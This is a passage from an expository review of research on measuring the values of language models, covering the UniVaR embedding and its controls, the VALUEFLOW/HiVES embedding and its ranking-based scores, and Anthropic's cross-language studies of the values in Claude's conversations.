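UniVaR does about equally well on values that played little part in its training. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 21.34% on GLOBE and 21.51% on ValuePrism, the two collections whose values differ most from the training set. It was 21.10% on the World Values Survey and 17.53% on Schwartz's questionnaire, which overlap most with the training set. The maximum number of questions per view also made little difference. Overall accuracy was between 18.01% and 20.37% with a maximum of one, five, 20 or 80 questions, and was highest with five.

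UniVaR's 20.37% is about what a program would score if it always recognised the original language of an answer but had to guess which model wrote it. Nine of the models answered in French, so the program would identify the right French pair one time in nine. Only ChatGPT answered in Swahili, so there it would always be right. Cahyawijaya and colleagues report balanced accuracy, in which every model–language pair counts equally, so the program's overall score would be the number of languages divided by the number of pairs. That is 25/127, or 20%, with the totals in the paper, and 26/115, or 23%, with the pairs it lists.

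However, UniVaR does not seem to work like that program. Only English has more than ten pairs, so a program that knew the language could include the right pair in its top ten about 96% of the time, compared with 61.70% for UniVaR. UniVaR is clearly less reliable at recognising languages, and some of its correct answers probably come from telling models apart. Separate scores for each language would show how many of its correct answers do.

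The results also combine the 42 pairs that UniVaR saw in training with the 73 that it did not. UniVaR could reach the same overall score with an accuracy of about 54% on the pairs it saw and no better than chance on the new ones. The scores for each question collection do not rule this out, because every collection includes answers from both groups.

### Checking for style and translation

The identification test shows that UniVaR can detect differences between answers from different sources, but not that these are differences in values. The final version of the paper names three other possible explanations: writing style, the choice of common words and translationese. Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran two controls for these.

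The first uses LIMA, a collection of general requests, such as one for a text-search algorithm in Python. Values should hardly affect the answers, so an embedding of values should not identify their source. The researchers report that UniVaR was substantially less accurate on these questions than on the ones that elicit values, though their text does not give the size of the drop. They conclude that UniVaR captures little besides values.

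If UniVaR relied on habits that a model shows in everything it writes, such as a preference for long sentences, it should have recognised them in the answers to LIMA, so this control counts against that explanation. But models also have habits that appear only when a question is sensitive. They may refuse, add a disclaimer or list arguments on both sides, which they are unlikely to do in an answer about Python. A simpler reason to expect a drop is that UniVaR was trained only on answers to questions about values, so even an embedding of pure style might struggle with computer code. A closer control would use questions that call for the same kind of advice but involve no conflict of values, such as how to get a wine stain out of a carpet.

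For the second control, the researchers used English versions of speeches in the European Parliament and tried to identify the original language from the embeddings. If UniVaR relied heavily on translationese, it should do well at this. With single sentences, its first guess was right 8.43% of the time, compared with between 12.34% and 17.59% for the ordinary embeddings. UniVaR's accuracy rose to 17.12% when the researchers used a format closer to its training data, with a machine translation in the question and the Parliament's English text as the answer. Most of the other embeddings scored higher in this format, up to 26.97%, but GloVe, an older embedding of single words, scored 13.75%.

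The paper does not state the chance level or the number of original languages, so it is hard to tell how close these scores are to chance. If there were nine equally common languages, for example, a random guess would be right 11.1% of the time, and five different guesses would include the right language 55.6% of the time. UniVaR's scores on single sentences, 8.43% and 58.73%, would then be close to chance, but its 17.12% in the question-and-answer format would be clearly above it. On that assumption, UniVaR still picks up some translationese, though less than most embeddings. The test is also more lenient than UniVaR's normal use, because human translators produced the Parliament's English text, whereas UniVaR's training rewarded it for recognising whatever traces NLLB leaves.

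The researchers also tried to move a model from one part of the embedding to another. They took Phi-2, a small model trained on English text, and trained it further on two other models' answers to ValuePrism questions. Each training example made Phi-2 more likely to produce an answer given in Chinese and less likely to produce one given in English. Over 3,000 steps, UniVaR's embedding of Phi-2's answers moved from the area for English towards the one for Chinese.

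Some of the answers changed in substance. The original Phi-2 answered "Not very important" when asked how important it is that friends and family can rely on you completely. After 1,000 training steps it called this very important, and after 3,000 it added that friends and families should help each other. But its style also changed. By the end, when asked whether to laugh at a friend's unfunny joke, it said that laughing "can promote the promotion of friendship". Phi-2 had apparently learned to write like a clumsy translation, so the experiment cannot show whether UniVaR responded to the new values or to the new style.

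### Labels that name the author

All of these difficulties arise because UniVaR labels each answer by the model and language that produced it, as a substitute for labelling the values it expresses. Suppose Mistral, on different occasions, gave both of the replies about a grown child's career in French, one favouring autonomy and the other family duty. The replies would have the same label, so training would make their embeddings more similar. If Mistral in French and Aya in Arabic both defended autonomy in almost the same words, training would push their embeddings apart.

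The distance between embeddings may still reflect how similar the answers are, even though the labels contain no information about similarity, because training can only separate sources that differ in some detectable way. If two sources answer almost every question alike, UniVaR will often confuse them, and their embeddings will stay close together despite the different labels. This argument is more convincing for the seven models that UniVaR never saw in training, because nothing directly pushed their embeddings apart. It is still unclear which similarities the distance reflects. Two models might be close because both defend autonomy, or because both begin by saying that they have no personal opinions.

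Cahyawijaya and colleagues compare individual answers. In one example, a user asks whether to get vaccinated with an experimental product. In English, ChatGPT replied that an AI assistant cannot give personal medical advice and suggested talking to a healthcare professional. In Chinese, it recommended that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible and that anyone with doubts talk to a doctor. The researchers describe this as a contrast between freedom of choice and social responsibility. But the English reply does not mention freedom, and the Chinese one does not mention protecting other people. It would be at least as accurate to say that ChatGPT declined to give advice in English and gave it in Chinese, a difference that may well matter to users.

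One list of examples pairs sources that are far apart in the embedding and express contrasting values, and a second pairs sources that are close together and express the same value. ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese are paired in both lists, as are SeaLLM in English and ChatGPT in Indonesian. This makes sense only if the distances are between individual answers rather than between sources. Even then, the researchers chose the examples and named the values themselves. A stronger test would have people label the values in a random sample of answers, without seeing the distances, and then check whether answers that are close together express the same values more often.

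Two experiments could separate values from authorship more directly. In the first, a single model would rewrite every answer in the same plain style while keeping its recommendation and reasons. If UniVaR could still identify the sources, style could not be the main reason it does so. In the second, one model would be told to argue, in one language, for autonomy in some answers and for duty in others. An embedding of values should separate the two groups, but UniVaR might not, because its training rewards similar embeddings for answers from the same source.

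Even if UniVaR passed both tests, its distances would show only that two sources answer differently. Someone would still have to read or label the answers to find out which value each source puts first.

### An embedding trained on value labels

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, trained an embedding called HiVES (hierarchical value embedding space) on labels that do name values. It draws on Schwartz's theory of basic values, moral foundations theory (which explains moral judgements by a few basic concerns, such as care and loyalty), the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven duties, and a classification of human rights.

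Each theory except Ross's has several levels. In Schwartz's theory, for instance, openness to change includes self-direction, which includes freedom of thought and freedom of action. To label a text, a panel of seven language models votes on the best category at the top level, then on the best one within that category, and so on. A vote counts if at least five models agree or the leading category is two votes ahead. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and people decide the cases that remain unclear. The panel also votes on whether the text supports or opposes the value.

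The first stage of training gives similar embeddings to texts that share a category and a direction. It does this at every level, so two texts about different kinds of self-direction should end up closer together than a text about self-direction and one about security. A second stage connects the theories through 274 short descriptions of situations that occur across them, such as telling a lie to protect someone's feelings. Both stages use a loss similar to UniVaR's, but with a different definition of a match. The two career replies should get different labels, self-direction for one and perhaps conformity for the other, even if the same model wrote both.

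Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with UniVaR on three measures. HiVES was more than 20% better at placing texts with closely related labels nearer to each other than texts with distantly related labels. It was also more than 50% better on the correlation between the similarity of two embeddings and the similarity of their labels. The third measure, on which HiVES also did better, checks whether the embedding represents different values by different directions.

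HiVES had a considerable advantage in this comparison because all three measures use the hierarchy and the kind of labels it was trained on, while UniVaR was trained on question–answer pairs with no value labels. The results still suggest that UniVaR's distances are a poor guide to which of Schwartz's values a text expresses. They do not show whether UniVaR's training made it better or worse at this, because Kim and colleagues compared it with HiVES's base model and not with its own, Nomic Embed. Kim and colleagues also did not test HiVES on identifying models and languages, although a good embedding of values might do badly at that if different models express similar values.

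Value labels have drawbacks too. Like a questionnaire, HiVES depends on fixed lists of values, which UniVaR was designed to avoid. It also depends on how the seven models interpret a text. If most of them label a son's obedience as conformity when his community would call it benevolence, HiVES will learn the wrong label. This matters especially for comparisons between languages, although Kim and colleagues extend their framework to Chinese, Korean and Arabic, and to Buddhist values.

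### Scoring the strength of a value

VALUEFLOW also includes a method for measuring how strongly an answer supports or opposes a value, which neither embedding measures by itself. Kim and colleagues found that when they asked different language models to rate the same text, for example from −10 to 10, the ratings varied widely. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models instead ranked texts against each other and the researchers calculated scores from the rankings, disagreement about whether a text supported or opposed the value fell to 29%, and the average variance between models fell from 12.6 to 2.1.

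Kim and colleagues turn rankings into scores with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each text a strength. The chance that a text comes first in a ranking is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the texts. The same rule then applies to the remaining texts for second place, and so on. With strengths of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the first text has a 48.9% chance of coming first, by the same calculation as in the InfoNCE example. The second then has a 52.5% chance of beating the third. The chance of this exact order is 0.489 × 0.525, or about 26%, compared with 17% if all three strengths were equal. The researchers estimate the strengths by finding the values that make many observed rankings most likely.

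They scored about 10,000 texts for each value in this way. A judge model scores a new answer by ranking it with five of these texts, chosen to cover the range from strong opposition to strong support. It then repeats this with two more sets. In a study with 25 people, the database scores differed from human ratings by an average of 1.4 points. When people compared two texts directly, their choice matched the order of the scores 85.3% of the time.

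These scores show the direction of differences, which would be hard to read from a UniVaR distance. Kim and colleagues told ten models to support or reject particular values and measured how far their answers moved. When the models were told to reject benevolence strongly, the answers from Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed, while those from Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way towards opposing it. Researchers could use the same method to test UniVaR by scoring the answers from its model–language pairs on each of Schwartz's values and checking whether pairs that are far apart in UniVaR also have different value profiles. If they did not, the distances would have to reflect something other than differences in those values.

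## What did UniVaR find in LLaMA 2, ChatGPT, JAIS and Yi?

The training data for UniVaR came from eight models. In the first version of the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested it on four others: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's LLaMA 2, Yi from the Chinese company 01.AI, and JAIS, a model from the United Arab Emirates built mainly for Arabic. The final version adds Llama 3, Command-R and the Persian model Maral, making seven models that were not used in training. The results describe how models answered in 2023 and 2024, and today's assistants run on much newer ones.

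| Model | Languages in the first version | Languages in the final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 25 |
| LLaMA 2 | English | 16 |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | Arabic and English |
| Yi | Chinese and English | Chinese and English |

ChatGPT is the best of the four models for testing whether a model's answers change with the prompt language. LLaMA 2 could not be used for this in the first version, although the abstract describes all four models as multilingual. Yi has a Chinese developer, so it is useful for comparing the influence of the developer's choices with that of the prompt language. Its English answers should resemble its Chinese answers if the developer's choices matter most, or LLaMA 2's English answers if the prompt language does.

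### The map

The maps in the first version show the average position of each model's answers in each language. These averages group by language, whichever model gave the answers, so Yi in English should be nearer to LLaMA 2 in English than to Yi in Chinese. JAIS is the only one of the four models that the researchers name as an exception. They conclude that a model's values come largely from the culture of the language it learned from.

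In the final version, which covers more languages, Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe three groups of languages that lie close together. They attribute the closeness of Chinese, Japanese and Korean to shared Confucian and Buddhist values, that of German, French and Spanish to shared European values, and that of Indonesian, Malay and Arabic to shared Islamic values. English lies apart from all three groups, including the European one.

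The first version also gives distances between the centroids of seven languages, calculated separately for questions from ValuePrism and from Schwartz's revised portrait questionnaire. These are some of them:

| Languages | ValuePrism | Schwartz | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic and Indonesian | 0.219 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| Arabic and Japanese | 0.282 | 0.211 | 0.247 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.421 | 0.188 | 0.304 |
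| French and German | not given | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| French and Indonesian | 0.346 | 0.395 | 0.370 |
| English and Arabic | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.584 |
| English and French | 0.633 | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| English and Chinese | 0.699 | 0.849 | 0.774 |

The overall pattern hardly depends on which questions are used. Across the 15 language pairs that have both figures, the correlation between the two columns is 0.86. Individual distances vary more. For example, Chinese and Japanese are the closest pair on Schwartz's questions but the fifth closest on ValuePrism's.

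The cultural explanations fit only some of these distances. Arabic is almost as close to Japanese as to Indonesian, and on Schwartz's questions it is closer to Japanese, which shared Islamic values cannot explain. French is much closer to Indonesian than to English. The text of the first version lists English and French among the close pairs but then says that English is relatively far from French. The distances support the second statement, since English and French are only the 17th closest of the 21 pairs.

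Japanese may be closer to Arabic than to English partly because the set of models differed by language. Only Aya and ChatGPT answered in Japanese in the first version. If every model counted equally, these two also supplied half of the Arabic answers but only a sixth of the English ones, which would bring Japanese closer to Arabic than to English even if the prompt language had no effect. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Aya and ChatGPT supplied a larger share of the German answers than of the Chinese ones, yet Japanese is twice as far from German (0.620) as from Chinese.

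In the final version, ChatGPT was the only model to answer in Malay, Thai, Tagalog, Swahili, Quechua and Haitian Creole. Malay's position on the map is therefore based only on ChatGPT's answers, and it might have been different with other models.

### Why English stands apart

The distances between English and the other six languages average 0.67, compared with 0.45 for pairs without English. The first version of the paper suggests this is because people in many cultures use English as a common language. The final version instead suggests colonisation and mass immigration as causes, and notes that the Inglehart–Welzel map also puts English-speaking countries in a separate group.

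English forms a separate group both in UniVaR's first version and on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but its nearest neighbours differ. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the English-speaking countries are next to Protestant and Catholic Europe and far from most Arabic-speaking countries. In UniVaR's first version, the closest language to English is Arabic, followed by Indonesian, German and French.

A simpler possible explanation for the gap between English and the other languages is machine translation, which all the answers except the English ones went through. If translation leaves any detectable trace, it will separate English from all the other languages at once. The researchers' test on European Parliament speeches suggests that UniVaR is less sensitive to such traces than most embeddings, but not that it ignores them. They could check by translating the English answers into, say, German and back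 before computing the embeddings. If English then moved towards the other languages, translation would account for at least part of the gap.

### Models that answer alike in every language

Aya and JAIS do not follow the general pattern. Their answers in different languages lie relatively close together, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues connect to how much translated text is in their training data. This is plausible, because a model that learns Arabic from translated English career advice will learn Arabic words for what English speakers tend to say about careers. In a poster on the final version, Cahyawijaya and colleagues also suggest that such models are less culturally relevant in the places where people speak these languages.

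The evidence is better for Aya than for JAIS. UniVaR was trained to treat Aya in each of its 12 languages as a separate source and to push these sources apart. If they still ended up close together, UniVaR probably detected little difference between them. It was not trained to separate JAIS in Arabic from JAIS in English. The JAIS comparison also covers only two languages, and Arabic is already the closest language to English in the first version.

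Two models are too few to show that translated text is the cause. Aya may give short, plain answers in every language, which would leave little information for an embedding to capture. In the first version, Aya and ChatGPT answered in the same 12 languages, so the researchers could have compared the average distance between languages for each model to show how unusual Aya is. But identifying the cause would require training two otherwise identical models, one on translated text and one on text written by native speakers.

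### Two pairs of answers

The poster claims a "strong correlation" between UniVaR's distances and human values, but gives examples rather than a correlation coefficient. The paper by Cahyawijaya and colleagues contains ten pairs of answers, five with contrasting values and five with the same value. Seven pairs differ in both model and language, and the other three compare ChatGPT's answers in different languages. No pair compares two models in the same language, so the examples cannot show how much the choice of model matters by itself.

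In the ChatGPT pair about an experimental vaccine, the researchers saw freedom of choice in the English answer and social responsibility in the Chinese one. But the English answer is a standard medical disclaimer, which ChatGPT might well have given to a question about a minor complaint such as a sore knee. Asking ChatGPT, in both languages, medical questions that involve no conflict of values would show whether the disclaimer is generally more common in English. If it is, the difference more likely comes from how OpenAI tuned the model in each language than from any view about freedom.

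The Chinese answer also seems to miss that the product is experimental. It never mentions this, and praises vaccination for preventing disease, as one might for an ordinary vaccine. ChatGPT may have ignored the word "experimental", or the translation program may have dropped it. If the program dropped it, ChatGPT answered two different questions, and comparing the values in its answers would make little sense.

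Another question is "If you are allowed to smoke marijuana, should you?" Aya, in Chinese, replied that marijuana is illegal and warned of prison, the death penalty and mental illness. JAIS, in English, said the effects depend on the dose and the person, and listed risks as well as benefits such as relaxation. The researchers describe this as a contrast between "security" and "personal freedom".

These answers differ in substance, since one condemns marijuana and the other weighs arguments for and against it. But they come from different models as well as different languages, so either or both could explain the difference. Aya's answer also fails to account for the condition that the user is allowed to smoke. It may reflect descriptions of China's law in Chinese texts as much as a priority for security.

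JAIS did not answer in Chinese, but both models answered in Arabic and English, so the researchers could have separated the two effects by comparing all four combinations. Here is an invented example, showing how often each model advises against marijuana:

| | Arabic | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aya | 90% | 80% |
| JAIS | 60% | 50% |

The full table shows a gap of 40 percentage points between Aya in Arabic and JAIS in English, with changing the model accounting for 30 points and changing the language for 10. Someone who saw only those two results might attribute the gap to language.

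The labels on the other contrasting pairs also show no consistent priority for any language. When a user asked whether to ignore a friend who had unknowingly hurt her feelings, ChatGPT in Chinese suggested keeping some distance for a while to protect her feelings, which the researchers label "emotional security". ChatGPT in Indonesian recommended talking openly, which they label "benevolence". Asked about giving all one's money to a noble cause, SeaLLM in English praised the gesture, while ChatGLM in Chinese began with the need for a financial safety net. The Chinese answers in these examples put the individual first, although the vaccine example might suggest the opposite.

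### Why distance is not a ranking

The distance between two sources does not show which value either of them puts first. Suppose three sources have the following centred scores, which are invented:

| | Autonomy | Family duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source A | +2 | −2 |
| Source B | 0 | 0 |
| Source C | −2 | +2 |

Source B is 2.8 units from both A and C, which are 5.7 units apart. If A and C swapped scores, all three distances would stay the same, although A would then put duty first. The distances also can't show that the sources disagree about autonomy and duty, because three sources that disagreed about wealth and honesty could be exactly as far apart.

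The distance of 0.774 between English and Chinese also does not show whether the models favour autonomy more in English, or whether autonomy contributes to the distance at all. It is also unclear how large a distance has to be to matter. The researchers could provide a baseline by randomly splitting one source's answers into two halves and measuring the distance between them. The distance between two languages would need to be clearly larger than that.

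Centroids also don't show how much individual answers vary. UniVaR identifies the right model and language for about one answer in five using nearest neighbours, so answers from different sources must overlap considerably even where their centroids are far apart.

### What a flat map distorts

UniVaR represents each answer by several hundred numbers. To plot the answers on a map, Cahyawijaya and colleagues reduce these to two with a program called UMAP. The first version used an older method, t-SNE, which has similar drawbacks. UMAP finds each answer's nearest neighbours in the full embedding and links them, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then places all the answers on a plane and, over many small steps, pulls linked answers together and pushes others apart.

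UMAP works well for showing which answers have similar neighbours, but the gaps between clusters are much less reliable. It measures closeness relative to each answer's surroundings, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size. Different settings or a different random start can also change the layout.

No method could avoid the problem completely, because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another. If four points form a square with sides of 1, for example, the diagonals are 1.41. Placing 25 languages equally far apart would require 24 dimensions.

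The distances in the first version have this problem too. For ValuePrism, there are six distances between Arabic, Japanese, Indonesian and French. If a flat map shows the other five correctly, it must place French and Indonesian either 0.18 or 0.55 apart, but the actual figure is 0.346. Any flat map must therefore get at least one of the six distances wrong, which also means the researchers did not measure these figures on a flat map. The published distances are a better guide than the pictures, though they still depend on what UniVaR learned to detect.

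*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also uses UMAP, but its map can be easier to interpret because it starts from named values. The study converts people's answers to the World Values Survey into scores on Schwartz's ten values, uses those scores to fix the map's layout, and then places models on it. It also sorts the respondents into clusters and gives the average value profile of each, so readers can compare a model's position with those of different groups of people. UniVaR's map has no such reference points because it contains only models' answers. The newer map still reduces ten dimensions to two, and it depends on how well answers about particular issues can stand in for basic values, which Schwartz himself doubts.

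### Moving Phi-2 across the map

The first version of the UniVaR paper ended by announcing work on transferring values between models. A later version reports the Phi-2 experiment, which used direct preference optimisation to make the model prefer answers given in Chinese over answers given in English.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tracked Phi-2's movement towards the Chinese answers by measuring the distance from the centroid of its answers to the centroids of the English and Chinese answers. Phi-2 answered in English throughout, so a model's position on the map does not depend only on the language it answers in.

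Phi-2's answers themselves suggest that some of the movement came from a change in expressed values. For example, its answers on how important it is to honour the traditional practices of one's culture shifted from openness towards tradition. The original model answered that it wanted to honour them, but also to explore the world and learn from other people. After 1,000 training steps, it answered that it held these practices dear because they gave people a sense of identity and a connection to their ancestors. After 3,000, it answered that traditional culture "must be respected and learned".

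But the experiment is a weak test of UniVaR, because Phi-2 learned from answers by ChatGLM and SeaLLM, two models in UniVaR's training data. UniVaR had already learned to recognise their Chinese answers by whatever features set them apart. Preference optimisation works on whole answers, so it would have taught Phi-2 those features whether they were values, recurring phrases or traces of translation. Phi-2 would probably have moved towards the Chinese answers even if its values had not changed.

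Yi's answers in Chinese and English would have been a better test, since UniVaR never saw Yi in training. The researchers could also have trained a second copy of Phi-2 on Chinese and English answers to questions that involve no conflict of values, such as how to descale a kettle. If the second copy moved as far towards Chinese as the first, that would suggest the movement reflected style rather than values.

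## Which values appear in real conversations in different languages?

UniVaR can show that two sources answer differently, but it does not identify the values involved, and its questions came from researchers, not users. Anthropic has access to what users ask its Claude models, and its researchers have used language models to identify the values in Claude's replies. Their first study, from April 2025, produced a long list of values, which their second, from July 2026, used to compare conversations in 20 languages.

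### Naming the values in a reply

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much judgement each conversation called for, from 1 (for example, a request for a chemical formula) to 4 (for example, a question about whether to leave a city job for a rural homestead). The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) rated 3 or 4.

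A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then listed the values in Claude's side of each conversation, naming each value in one to four words. Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response, even if the response doesn't state it. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role expresses "personal agency", while advice to use it to build new skills expresses "professional growth".

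Two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, illustrate the method. In the first, a user wants proof that currency trading violates Islamic law. The assistant explains that scholars disagree and recommends consulting one. The labels are "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In the second, a user wants shorter titles for listings of plastic food, and the labels are "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Both conversations passed the filter for subjectivity, but only the first involves what most people would call a question of values.

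The full sample contained 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most frequent were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five make up nearly a quarter of all the labels, while three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The rarer values include "filial piety", which would matter a great deal for the question about a grown child's career.

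### Tasks and users

Some values depend heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" is unusually common in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, first author Saffron Huang adds that the top value was "expertise" in marketing for the beauty industry and "intellectual humility" in philosophical discussions about AI.

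To find these associations, Huang and colleagues compare how often a value appears in a task with how often it would appear there if values and tasks were unrelated. They calculate

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)),

where O is the actual count, E the expected count, *p* the value's share of all labels and *q* the task's share. Suppose there are 100,000 labels, of which 1,000 are "healthy boundaries" and 2,000 come from relationship advice. (These numbers are invented.) The expected count is 2% of 1,000, or 20. If the actual count is 120, r is 100/√(20 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 22.7. The researchers treat anything above 4.33 as significant, a strict threshold that allows for the large number of comparisons.

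A high r is good evidence that an association is real, but a poor measure of how strong it is. For example, a value with 10% of the labels, in a task with 20% of them, has an expected count of 2,000. If its actual count is 2,900, or 1.45 times the expected count, r is 23.7. The r for "healthy boundaries" is slightly lower, although that value is six times as frequent as expected. Huang and colleagues conclude that "historical accuracy" (24.55) is more strongly linked to controversial history than "creative collaboration" (20.73) is to science fiction, but the difference may partly reflect how common each value and task is.

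The values Claude expresses also depend on the user's. Users expressed or implied a value in 64.3% of conversations. Claude supported that value in two thirds of these conversations and strongly resisted it in fewer than one in twenty. When the user displayed a value and Claude was supportive, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. Comparisons between languages therefore have to account for differences in what users want and what they say they care about.

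### From 339 labels to four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* attempts to compare the values that appear in real conversations in different languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. They drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, taking about 5,000 conversations for each model–language pair. Indonesian therefore counts as much as English in the overall averages, regardless of how often each is used on Claude.ai.

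The team grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones, and a model marked whether each one appeared in each conversation. The model was Sonnet 4.6 and the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The model also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could control for them.

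Controlling for the task matters because users may bring different problems in different languages. Suppose Claude expresses warmth in 60% of conversations about personal troubles and 20% of conversations about business, whatever the language. If half the Hindi conversations are about personal troubles, the overall rate in Hindi is 40%. If only a quarter of the Russian ones are, the rate in Russian is 30%. Comparing conversations about the same kind of task removes this difference of ten percentage points, which has nothing to do with how Claude behaves. (These percentages are invented, too.)

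The researchers then looked for groups of values that tend to appear together. Replies with the label "warm" often also have the label "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". This makes it possible to give each conversation a score on an axis from warmth to rigor, with a positive or negative weight for each value. Here is a simplified version with four values and invented weights:

| | Warmth (+0.6) | Encouragement (+0.4) | Rigor (−0.6) | Accuracy (−0.4) | Score |
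| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation 1 | present | present | absent | absent | +1.0 |
| Conversation 2 | absent | absent | present | present | −1.0 |
| Conversation 3 | present | present | present | present | 0 |
| Conversation 4 | absent | absent | absent | absent | 0 |

Conversations 3 and 4 have the same score, although one expresses all four values and the other none. A shift towards warmth can likewise mean more warmth, less rigor or both. The problem is worse for the depth-brevity and candor-execution axes. The Decoder reports that both values on each of these axes could appear in the same conversation, whereas more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution.

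The study has four axes. This table gives some of the values that contribute most to each end, and the languages in which Claude leaned that way:

| One end | Languages | Other end | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference (accommodation, adaptability) | Arabic | Caution (responsibility, harm reduction) | English |
| Warmth (positive framing, encouragement) | Hindi, Arabic | Rigor (accuracy, transparency) | English, Russian |
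| Depth (nuance, critical thinking) | English | Brevity (compliance, accommodation) | Arabic |
| Candor (intellectual honesty, humility) | Dutch | Execution (results orientation, optimization) | Indonesian |

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder, this is a share of the variation left after controlling for task, topic and user values, so the share of all variation in Claude's values would be different. If all 339 labels counted equally and were unrelated, any four of them would cover 1.2%. The axes do much better than that, but they still leave out 85% of the variation.

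### How large are the differences?

Anthropic measures differences between models in standard deviations from the average of all conversations. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). Sonnet 4.6 leans towards deference (0.14), warmth (0.17) and brevity (0.14). Opus 4.6 leans towards deference (0.09), rigor (0.10) and brevity (0.08).

These differences are small. The largest gap on the first axis, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, is 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Differences between the three models would explain about 3% of the variation on this axis. Users may still notice the difference over many conversations, and Anthropic says Claude.ai users have remarked on how often Opus 4.7 hedges.

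Each model's position is also relative to the average of the three. Sonnet 4.6 "leans towards deference" because it is more deferential than that average, but it may still express caution more often than deference. Adding a very cautious fourth model would move all three towards deference even if their replies stayed the same. Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the three positions should roughly cancel out, as they do on the first and third axes. If they also cancel out on the warmth axis, Opus 4.7 is at about 0.07 towards rigor, slightly behind Opus 4.6, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor.

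The order of the languages alone is a poor guide to how much they differ, because in a sample this large even very small differences can be statistically significant. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so if these are independent, a gap of just over 0.02 standard deviations between two languages would be significant. With a gap that small, a random conversation in the warmer language would score higher on warmth than one in the other language less than 51% of the time.

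Claude's position varies most between languages on warmth–rigor and candor–execution, and least on deference–caution and depth–brevity. But deference–caution and depth–brevity are the axes on which Opus 4.7 differs most from the other models. If changing the language only made Claude behave more or less like Opus 4.7, the same axes should vary most in both comparisons.

The directions overlap, however. In English, Claude leans towards caution, rigor, depth and candor, as Opus 4.7 does. In Arabic, it leans towards deference, warmth and brevity, as Sonnet 4.6 does, and also towards execution. Using the same model in Arabic instead of English may therefore change its responses in some of the same ways as switching from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4.6.

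On the warmth axis, Anthropic reports that Claude used more polite language and humour in Hindi and Arabic, and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

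### What the controls leave out

The controls for task, topic and user values can only remove differences that their labels capture. Two users might both want advice on a CV, but one writes three friendly paragraphs and the other a single blunt line, and Claude may respond to the tone. Anthropic lists age, profession, region and writing style as things that could influence Claude's values and need further study. For example, if people who use Claude in Hindi are younger on average than those who use it in Dutch, a difference between the languages could be partly due to age.

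The control for user values may be especially incomplete. In the 2025 study, the researchers counted only values that users stated directly, partly to protect their privacy, and found none in 54.9% of conversations. If the 2026 labels work similarly, many conversations have no recorded user values to adjust for. The control could also hide some of Claude's own values. A warm reply may lead a user to write more warmly in the next message, and adjusting for the user's warmth would then remove some of Claude's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not show who expressed a value first.

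The three controls do not include conversation length, which could affect several axes at once. Warnings, explanations and admissions of uncertainty all take up space, so a longer reply is more likely to be labelled cautious, deep or candid. If Claude writes more in English than in Arabic, that alone could produce part of the English profile. Such a difference should not be dismissed as an error, because Claude partly determines how long its replies are. But comparing replies of similar length would show whether Claude is more cautious in English or simply writes more.

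Asking the same question in several languages prevents differences between users from affecting the comparison, but the question may be one that no user has asked.

### Claude as a judge of Claude

Anthropic uses Claude to label its own conversations, which lets Anthropic study hundreds of thousands of them without people reading them. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness because its training stresses helpfulness, but may also be better than another model at recognising the principles behind its own replies.

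For comparing languages, a bias matters most if it differs between them. Suppose Claude expresses warmth in half its replies in both Hindi and Russian. If the labelling model notices 80% of the warm replies in each language, it will report 40% for both, which is too low but gives the right comparison. If it notices 90% in Hindi and 70% in Russian, it will report 45% and 35%, and the researchers will see a difference that doesn't exist. (These numbers are invented.)

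Politeness could cause this kind of error. Hindi has three levels of formality for "you", and the polite form is often the normal way to address a stranger. A labelling model might label it as warmth or respect, while the same sentence in English has no such cue. Russian also has a polite "you", so this alone could not explain the contrast between Hindi and Russian, but greetings, compliments and thanks follow similar conventions.

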